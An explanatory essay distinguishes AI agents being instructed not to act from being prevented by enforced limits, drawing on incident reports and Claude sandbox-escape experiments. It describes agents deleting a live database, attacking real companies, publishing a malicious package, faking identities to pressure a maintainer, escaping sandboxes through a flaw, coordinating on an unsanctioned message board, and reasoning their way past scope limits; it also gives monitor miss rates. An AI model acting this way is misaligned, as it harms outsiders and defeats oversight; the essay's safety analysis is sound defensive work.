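# Evidence that an AI system was prevented from doing something rather than asked not to

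## What it means to ask, train, block or record

Developers give two kinds of reason for believing that an AI system will not do something harmful. One is behavioral assurance, which is evidence that the developer told the model not to do it, trained it not to, and ran tests in which it seldom or never did. This evidence describes what the model tends to do. The other is an enforced constraint, which is something outside the model, such as a withheld password or a closed network connection, that stops the action whatever the model outputs. A company can rely on either when it tells customers that "the agent will not delete your data," but different events would make the claim false in each case.

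The difference matters most for AI agents. An agent connects a model to tools, memory and outside data so it can plan and act without a person directing each step. Six government cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe agents in roughly these terms in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Companies now give agents a lot of power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that they would have refused to do so a year earlier.

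### One database, four pieces of evidence

Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions uses an agent to look up and correct records in its live database, which holds customers' accounts and orders. The agent must not delete the database. What evidence could the company show someone who thinks the agent might?

The company could show (a) a system prompt that forbids deletion. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of each task, and the model takes it in with the rest of its input. The company could also show (b) the results of training and testing. Safety training is further training of an existing model on extra data to make it safer; *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it safety fine-tuning in its glossary. Testing includes evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, how it behaves or where it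 is vulnerable. The company could show (c) that the agent logs in with a credential that does not allow deletion. This relies on a permission, which is a right to use a given file, tool, account or network that software outside the model grants or withholds. Or the company could show (d) a log, which is a record that software writes of the agent's actions as they happen, and in which a deletion would appear.

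A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, collects several definitions, most of which limit the software inside to the resources it is authorized to use. A monitor is a program or person that reviews an agent's actions and may block them. The boundary is the limit that a permission or sandbox sets on what the agent can reach.

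To be useful to a decision-maker, evidence has to be tied to a conclusion. A safety case does this with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AI developers borrowed the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artifact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. For the database, the claim might be that the agent cannot delete customer tables, and the evidence might be a printout of its account's rights. The argument would be that the account lacks the right needed to delete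 tables and that the agent has no other way in. The scope would name the agent, the model version, the database and the date. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the claim, such as a spare administrator password in a file the agent can open, and the case has to include an answer to it.

The four pieces of evidence support four rather different claims.

| Evidence | Exact claim it supports |
|---|---|
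| (a) A prompt that forbids deletion | On every run with this prompt, the model's input contained an instruction not to delete the database. |
| (b) Training and tests | This version of the model, in these test situations, deleted the database in so many trials out of so many. |
| (c) A credential that cannot delete | The database server refuses any deletion command that arrives under this credential. |
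| (d) A log | If a deletion passes through the server while logging is on, a record of it will exist afterward. |

### What would have to go wrong

Claim (a) is unlikely to be false unless the software loads an old prompt, but it can be true even if the agent deletes the database. To conclude that "the agent will not delete the database," the company needs three more premises: the model follows the instruction, recognizes every command that would breach it, and reads no other text that overrides it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance casts doubt on the first, warning that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. It also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

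Claim (b) describes past trials, and it applies to live use only if live use resembles them. The same agencies warn that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The model itself may also change, since many firms rent models from outside suppliers who, as Lee and colleagues point out, can update them without notice. A single rate can also hide how much an attack's success depends on persistence. On one benchmark of prompt injection, Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Both figures are good evidence, and which one the company should use depends on how often and how cleverly someone will try to attack the system.

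Claim (c) depends on a machine check, so configuration errors and software faults can make it false. The phrase "cannot delete" can also hide important details, as it does in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. *Privileges*, a page of the PostgreSQL manual, lists separate rights to delete rows, empty a table and change existing values. The agent in the example needs the right to change values because its job is to correct records. With that right alone, it could overwrite every customer's details without deleting anything. The right to destroy a whole table comes with owning it. An administrator cannot grant or revoke that right separately, and members of the owning role can inherit it. An owner that has given up its ordinary rights can always grant them back to itself, and none of these limits apply to a superuser, the most powerful type of account.

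Withdrawing a right may not remove it either. *REVOKE.7*, begriffs open source's copy of the manual page for the command that withdraws rights, states that an account holds its own rights, those of every role it belongs to, and those open to everyone. An inspector who checks only the rights granted directly to the agent's account could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no right to delete. The six agencies add that a system that checks rights once at start-up, instead of at each request, can keep allowing an action after the right to it has been withdrawn.

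Claim (d) can fail only if the deletion happens by a route that nobody logs, someone switches logging off, or the agent is able to alter the record. The agencies illustrate the last case with an invented example in which a patching agent with broad write access is asked to install an update and clear the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise keeping agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. Even an intact record may be hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that when planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

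### The test

An AI system has been prevented from doing something, rather than asked not to, if it would fail even when trying its best to do it. "Trying" here means that the model's outputs aim at the forbidden result with all the skill the model has, whether because it misread the task, followed text planted by an attacker, or acquired a goal by accident in training. The word implies nothing about an inner life.

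Some arithmetic makes the question more exact. The attempt rate, *a*, is how often a model tries to do the forbidden thing when it has the opportunity. The boundary failure rate, *b*, is how often the boundary is absent, misconfigured or broken when an attempt comes. The chance of a deletion per opportunity is then

*P*(deletion) = *a* × *b*.

If the agent attempts a deletion once in 1,000 opportunities and the boundary fails in one attempt out of 100, the chance is one in 100,000. The test sets *a* to 1. What remains, one in 100, is the part of the safety that the boundary supplies by itself. Where there is no boundary, *b* is 1 and everything rests on the attempt rate. (The value of *b* has to come from determined attempts, since a model searching for a gap will find more of them than a model that blunders into one.)

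Evidence (a) and (b) fail the test because they bear only on *a*. They are still useful, since a thousandfold cut in attempts is worth having. Evidence (c) passes if the configuration is what the company thinks it is. If the agent cannot alter or bypass the log, claim (d) holds however hard the agent tries to defeat it, but the log would only record how the company lost its database, not prevent the loss.

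Other writers make nearly the same distinction. Anthropic separates measures that shape what an agent "tends to do" from those that determine what it can reach. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, describe a boundary as limits that "hold even when the agent is wrong" about what it is doing. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) goes further and argues that safety is a property of the surrounding system, not of the model. According to *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), assurance from training is limited to what can be measured, while assurance from an outside check at the moment of action is limited to what can be proved. The PostgreSQL rules suggest some caution about that contrast, since proving that the server refused one command does not show what the account could do with another.

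### Hard cases

An AI monitor that blocks actions is only partly a boundary. Suppose that every database command must wait for a second model's approval. If the wiring is sound, no command can run without that approval, but whether the monitor rejects a deletion still depends on the second model's behavior. Anthropic has measured such a monitor in Claude Code, its programming agent. The monitor wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent oversteps. If each miss were independent and a block did not end the session, an agent that tried ten such actions would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Real attempts are not independent, and the 17% comes from overeager agents, not ones looking for a weakness, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets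 through.

Much the same split applies when a person approves each step. Software can guarantee that no deletion goes ahead without a click, but not that the person understood the request. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure is not an error rate, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. If an agent chooses when to ask for permission, it has, in effect, only an instruction to ask. The six agencies recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it.

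A trained refusal is easier to mistake for a limit on what the model can do. Someone who asks an agent for a deletion ten times and is refused each time may well conclude that the agent can't do it. Lee and colleagues put tool-access limits and refusal policies into one class of claim, in which safety comes from restricted abilities. This merges two things that need separating here, though it may suit a catalog of safety cases, and they say that their categories overlap. When a model refuses, it isn't trying, and the test assumes that it is. By contrast, a model too weak to do something fails even when it tries its best, for as long as it stays that weak. Few agents fit for database work would be too weak to issue a deletion command.

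A prompt can also describe a limit instead of setting one, such as "you have no internet access" or "your account is read-only." If a closed network or a restricted account already enforces the limit, the sentence adds no protection. Otherwise it is false, and it doesn't even forbid anything. A reviewer can confirm that deleting the line never changes what the agent is able to do, so the line is no evidence of a boundary. A product's feature list can mislead in a similar way. The UT Austin slides list as a common misunderstanding the belief that an agent's sandbox is on by default. In Claude Code, according to the slides, it is off until the user turns it on.

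### Prevented from what, and by which route

A constraint prevents a model of some assumed level of capability from taking a specified action by a specified set of routes, not from causing harm in general.

As the database example showed, blocking one action can leave a similar one available, since an account that cannot delete rows may still be able to overwrite them. Routes are harder to list than actions. The agent might reach the same data through the database server, the hosting service's control panel, a backup system or another agent with wider rights, and a rule on one tool covers only that tool. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that if every effect an agent has on the world passes through a checking program that can observe every effect, the agent stays within its written limits however the model behaves, even under an attacker's control. An engineer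 still has to show that a real system meets those conditions. Anthropic describes a case in which data left through a destination that its network filter correctly allowed, while the sandbox worked as designed.

A boundary that holds against one model may have a gap that a more capable model finds. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

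A careful version of the company's claim would therefore be that an agent no more capable than the models testers tried against this boundary, using this credential inside this sandbox, cannot remove rows or tables from the live database through the server or the hosting account. This wording makes clear that the claim does not cover overwriting. Buhl and colleagues similarly ask that a safety case state which changes to the system or its deployment it covers and which require an updated case. For the database agent, a stronger model, an additional tool or a new role for its account would each require an update.

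## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite a stated freeze on changes. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported agents that had acted against real people or companies during tests. In each case an agent did something its operators did not want, but the limits on the agents differed in kind. AISI had set no limits on internet use. Replit's freeze was only an instruction. Anthropic and its testing partner believed that a network was closed when it was open. OpenAI had a working barrier, which failed because of an unknown software flaw.

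Four questions help tell such cases apart: what limit the organization claimed, what evidence it had for that limit beforehand, what happened, and what check would have exposed the gap between the claimed limit and the actual one.

Most of the cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice target. Testers often switch off the filters that protect the public product to measure what the underlying model can do. With the filters off, safety depends on the model's training and the isolation of the test environment.

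### No limit set

AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times, on seven models, in the summer of 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would match what a capable human attacker can do. It gave them no specific instruction against misusing the open internet or deceiving people. AISI writes that it was not clear before this that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It therefore relied on behavioral evidence, namely the models' training and a judgment, made for earlier and weaker models, that the risk was acceptable. AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

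In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

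The total number of runs is known here, which is rare in incident reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Because nothing blocked the agents' access to the internet, the boundary failure rate was 1, and these fractions estimate the per-run attempt rate alone.

These estimates are uncertain. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope, which probably pushed it toward stranger solutions, although AISI adds that agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained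 line of activity by one agent, so the count of nine runs may overstate how many separate times the behavior arose.

The only real boundary in these tests was the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's internal systems. No agent tried to break out of them. That is mildly good news about how often agents try to escape, but it is not evidence that the virtual machines would have stopped one that tried.

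*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said both its agents had violated internet-access rules. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's account, in which access was deliberately open, the agents had no specific instruction against using it, and the two OpenAI actions came from one run. Nothing enforced a limit on access in either version, so if a written rule did exist for those agents, their part of the case would count as a limit that was only stated.

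Inspecting the network settings would have revealed nothing wrong, because they were set as AISI intended. The useful check would have been to ask, before the runs, what the newest model could do to outsiders over an open connection if it tried. AISI used to grant internet access by default in these tests. It now plans to justify access each time, and to add finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during the run.

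In October 2026, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A website's protection from the tests now depends on whether the test machine can reach it, rather than on how Claude chooses to treat it. The cut covers evaluations, but some of the behavior occurred in internal use.

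### A limit only stated

Replit's freeze was an instruction, like the prompt in the database example, so it could only affect how often the agent attempted a forbidden action. Testing a deletion on a copy of the database with the agent's own account would have shown in advance whether the command would succeed.

OpenAI had a milder case in 2026 with a model built to work on one task for a long time. The model had found an improvement on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to report the result only in Slack, the workplace chat program. IT Brief UK reports that it instead followed the benchmark's public instructions and opened a pull request, a proposed code change that outsiders can read.

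No attacker was involved. The agent had two texts available and followed the one its operators had not meant it to follow. The length of the run may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring. A reviewer could have spotted the problem without reading any instructions by checking whether the agent's account had permission to publish outside the company, which it did not need if the result had to stay in Slack.

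### A limit believed to be enforced but absent

Anthropic's four incidents came from tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic stated in every prompt that Claude had no internet access, but the network was open.

Apparently the only evidence that the sandbox was closed was an assumption shared by Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of the misconfiguration until late July 2026. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It said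 it had needed several, including a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed where it should be.

The consequences varied with the model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, which extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, and it carried on.
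- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or less before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
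- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the exercise started would have been a simple way to expose the gap. Anthropic lists careful validation of every path to the internet first among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.

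OpenAI, another Irregular client, disclosed that a misconfiguration by the firm had connected OpenAI's agents to the internet, according to Country News. Two developers were therefore wrong about the network access of their test environments, and Irregular supplied both.

Telling Claude that it had no internet access, when it did, probably did some harm. Anthropic thinks it may have led the model to doubt that the systems it encountered were real. Claude broke no rule by going online, because the prompts neither forbade it nor said which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks its partners to write such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to say which targets are in scope. This should reduce attempts to cross those boundaries, but it would not have closed the connection.

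### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's explanation of these events changed over the summer. On July 30 it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). Anthropic had given the models a false premise, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped by itself.

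By August 31 Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Its full assessment, published in September, identifies the alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if this were the real internet. It then reasoned that this was not the real internet, partly because the machine's calendar showed 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.

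In July, Anthropic largely relied on the models' written reasoning to judge what they believed. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Closer reading, study of the models' internal activity, and reruns of the transcripts with altered evidence all supported the less charitable account, although the evidence from internal activity was weak. The reruns also undermined the reassuring part of the July account, because the research model usually continued its attack when Anthropic ran it again.

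After the revision, Anthropic still finds that every model kept to its assigned task and that none tried to hide what it had done. It also still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The two readings are compatible because they explain different factors that are multiplied together. The open network made the boundary failure rate 1, so an attempt could succeed. Biased reasoning and recklessness help explain why there was an attempt. On the July account alone, fixing the network settings could settle the matter, but on the September account the same model remains a danger wherever another boundary turns out to be missing.

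The behavioral evidence was also incomplete. These models had been through safety training, and Anthropic audits its models before release, but the audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope. Two kinds of assurance therefore failed in the same runs, and checking the connection would have exposed only one of the failures.

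### A real limit that broke

In OpenAI's case, an actual barrier initially restricted the models' network access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the ability to exploit software flaws. The first public statement from OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install software packages, through a service that OpenAI hosted itself. The agents had no direct internet access. They got out through a zero-day (a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker) in that package service.

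The evidence from before the incident is hard to assess. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it "had tested and validated this sandbox," but it gives no method or date and does not say how capable the attacker in the test was. The package service could also reach the internet, so the sandbox's isolation depended on the security of that one program.

Part of the barrier worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the outbound network controls blocked one agent when it tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through the package service.

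OpenAI also intended that agents working on separate tasks should not communicate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of these agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

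The agents did not need a software flaw to create such a board. The earlier agents that built the first one in May used a login that OpenAI had given to all of them, and as METR understands it, the package service is not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI expected the agents to stay separate from one another but never enforced this. It did enforce their separation from the internet, although that barrier failed.

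Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19 agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security alerts detected that activity the same day, and on July 20 the company linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

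Long before then, OpenAI had evidence that the isolation was unreliable:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw instances of disallowed internet access.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service at administrator level. OpenAI repaired it, and the security tests resumed on July 7.
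- On July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route.

For about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the claim that these environments were isolated had at times been false, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate the message board or its significance. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were running elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests.

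A review of settings could not be expected to find an unknown flaw, but a determined attack might have found it. After the repair on July 5, OpenAI could have had the same model attack the repaired environment, under supervision and with nothing valuable in reach, before restarting the tests. Agents found the new route within about a day of the restart, so such a trial had a fair chance of finding it first. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and wants several independent controls for each security goal. It also wants its own agents to keep trying to break those controls, because changes to a system can reopen gaps that an earlier test had ruled out.

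Nearly all the public evidence about how good the barrier was comes from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike help validate its key findings. METR and its partner Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions outside the investigation's scope.

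### The limits that held

The number of cases can't show that enforced limits fail about as often as instructions do. An incident report usually gives only the combined result of how often systems attempted a prohibited action and how often the boundary failed, without giving either rate separately.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It found that Claude broke into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be this low because Claude rarely misbehaves when the network is open, or equally because it often does but the network was almost always blocked. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the runs in which the network was actually open.

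Limits that work are rarely reported publicly. Readers know that OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent because the refusal appears in an account of a breach. The same is true of a Hugging Face credential that let an agent read one machine but did not permit the wider listings and stored secrets the agent requested. When an agent gives up after a refusal, there is normally no report, and people learn of it only if the software records refusals and somebody reads the records.

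The best evidence of limits that held comes from Anthropic's August review of its recent internal tests. Among evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found none in which a model broke the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but without compromising any system beyond the sandbox. The result is encouraging but hard to weigh without knowing how many of the models tried to get out. The lack of escapes would be strong evidence for the boundary if models had made thousands of determined attempts, but no evidence if they had never tried.

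The known incidents also include only those that someone found and chose to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had by then traced about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two affected organizations it first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

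The incidents are best used to refute claims that something cannot happen, since a single case can still do that. The table sorts them by the kind of limit in place.

| Kind of limit | Case | Limit claimed | Evidence beforehand | What happened | Check that would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set | AISI's tests, July 2026 | None on internet use | Models' training and a risk judgment made for earlier models | Agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs | Ask what the newest model could do with open access |
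| None set on live web access | Anthropic's internal tests, reported October 2026 | Restrictions on individual sites | Claude's expected behavior | Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions | List the real sites that a test could affect |
| Only stated | Replit, July 2025 | A freeze on changes | The instruction itself | The agent deleted a live database | Try a deletion on a copy with the agent's account |
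| Only stated | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Results go only to Slack | The instruction itself | The model opened a public pull request | See whether the account can publish outside the company |
| Believed enforced, but absent | Anthropic's four incidents, January to July 2026 | No internet access | An assumption shared with the testing partner | Claude broke into real systems in seven runs | Try to reach an outside address before the test |
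| Believed enforced, but absent | OpenAI's separation of agents, May to July 2026 | Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | The intended design | Roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board in July | Have one agent leave a note and another look for it |
| Real, but broken | OpenAI's separation from the internet, May to July 2026 | Network use only for installing packages | Testing and validation by OpenAI | Agents got out through unknown flaws and attacked Hugging Face | Set the strongest model to attack the barrier, and repeat after each repair |

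## What experiments on instructions and training show

Incident reports seldom give the attempt rate by itself. An experimenter can measure it by deliberately leaving a boundary unenforced and counting how often a model crosses it. The experimenter can then change the model's instructions or training and see how much the rate changes.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic ran several experiments of this kind on its Claude models. In one, a clear rule cut attempts by up to 96%. In another, a similar rule lost more than half its effect within three model turns. Training also made a large difference, though Anthropic's tests did not always show it at the time.

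### A sandbox with deliberate holes

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that gives a Claude agent a routine task inside a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait outside the sandbox may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may press the agent to search widely or to hurry, but it never asks the agent to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one to keep the test away from real systems. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it builds into its products.

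Anthropic separately measures whether the agent tries to reach outside its sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds for thinking it is allowed to. The newest models tested, the Claude 5.5 family and Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same range, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani round it to "a fifth to a third."

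Misuse was much rarer. The newest models misused what they found in 0.6–1.6% of tests, while Claude Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%, as Loupia (2026) also reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Mythos 5.1, released between them, did so in 12.7%.

The relevant attempt rate depends on what the agent must not do. If a company claims that its agent will not use a password it has no right to, the rate is about 1%. If it claims that the agent will stay inside its workspace, the rate is 21–32%, and a customer who heard only the 1% figure would underestimate it.

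Anthropic then added a system prompt that named the type of sandbox, stated the limits on access, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked a permission. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96%, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. A drop from 21% to 2% is a cut of about 90%, so the smallest reductions, near 68%, presumably came from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, where the rules were most needed.

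Anthropic also gave the agents a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and turned on auto mode, Claude Code's monitor. With all three measures in place, misuse fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. Because the monitor blocks actions, this result is weak evidence about the effect of instructions alone. Anthropic cautions that the rates are specific to this test and are not probabilities for ordinary use, and that none of the measures replaces a properly configured and patched sandbox.

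### Facts and rules

The prompt in Siren mixed facts about the sandbox with rules about it. Researchers came closer to separating the two by rerunning the incident transcripts. They replayed a transcript up to a chosen point, changed a piece of text, and let the model continue, then had another model grade what it did.

Anthropic tried three additions to the transcript in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and measured how often the model then acted against that company.

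| Text added | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice in the company's own output that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

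(The percentages all fit 48 reruns per condition, which is probably the number Anthropic used.)

The domain record made almost no difference because it contained nothing new to the model. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it had permission to be there. When they asked who had given that permission, it always said that its actions were not permitted. Unprompted, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The model had the relevant fact but did not draw the conclusion its operators would have wanted, which a rule states directly.

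The drop from 23% to 0% has more than one possible explanation, because the notice and the note differ in who wrote them, how forceful they are and where they appear. The reruns also begin in the middle of a long attack, and a model may continue partly because the transcript is already full of attacking. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, which could make the absolute rates too high but matters less for comparisons between rows.

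Facts also had little effect on Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package during its incident, unless they were unambiguous. Researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to that plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When researchers added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

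Rules have a different weakness, which is that they fade. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns passed before the moment of harmful action. (A turn here is one step of the model's own reasoning and action.)

| Turns between reminder and action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
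| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect," in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and it found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A rule given before the model starts a course of action may last longer than one that interrupts it, and Siren's system prompt worked well. Still, the incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so three turns is a very short time for a rule to lose more than half its effect.

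An instruction can also give the model something else to do. The internal research model in Anthropic's incidents searched for other machines after its target shut down. When researchers added to its instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it quit within four turns in every rerun that started from the shutdown. In reruns that started later, when it was already debating whether it was on the real internet, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

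Anthropic's guidance of August 31 asks testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. These reruns, published later, in September, give that rule some support, although neither they nor Siren compared the two wordings directly. A simpler argument for the rule is that an instruction not to use the network still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a claim that the network is closed would be false.

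### Tasks with no permitted solution

Under the same guidance, testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because agents that run out of permitted options tend to try ones that aren't permitted. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had accidentally made impossible, in which a model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service.

Anthropic built this situation into two simulated tests. One recreates the summer's incidents as a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic found that in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package, faking an identity or deceiving a person. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In the other test, models work on ordinary coding and data tasks that they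 cannot finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are improvements on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm less often than either in the same exercise. Because each task had a stated scope, the figures of 31% and 33% also measure how often an instruction fails when the model cannot complete the task while obeying it.

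These percentages don't transfer to real use. An AI model acting as auditor builds each scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior, which probably raises the rates. Nobody knows how often agents in real use are given an impossible task with unclear limits.

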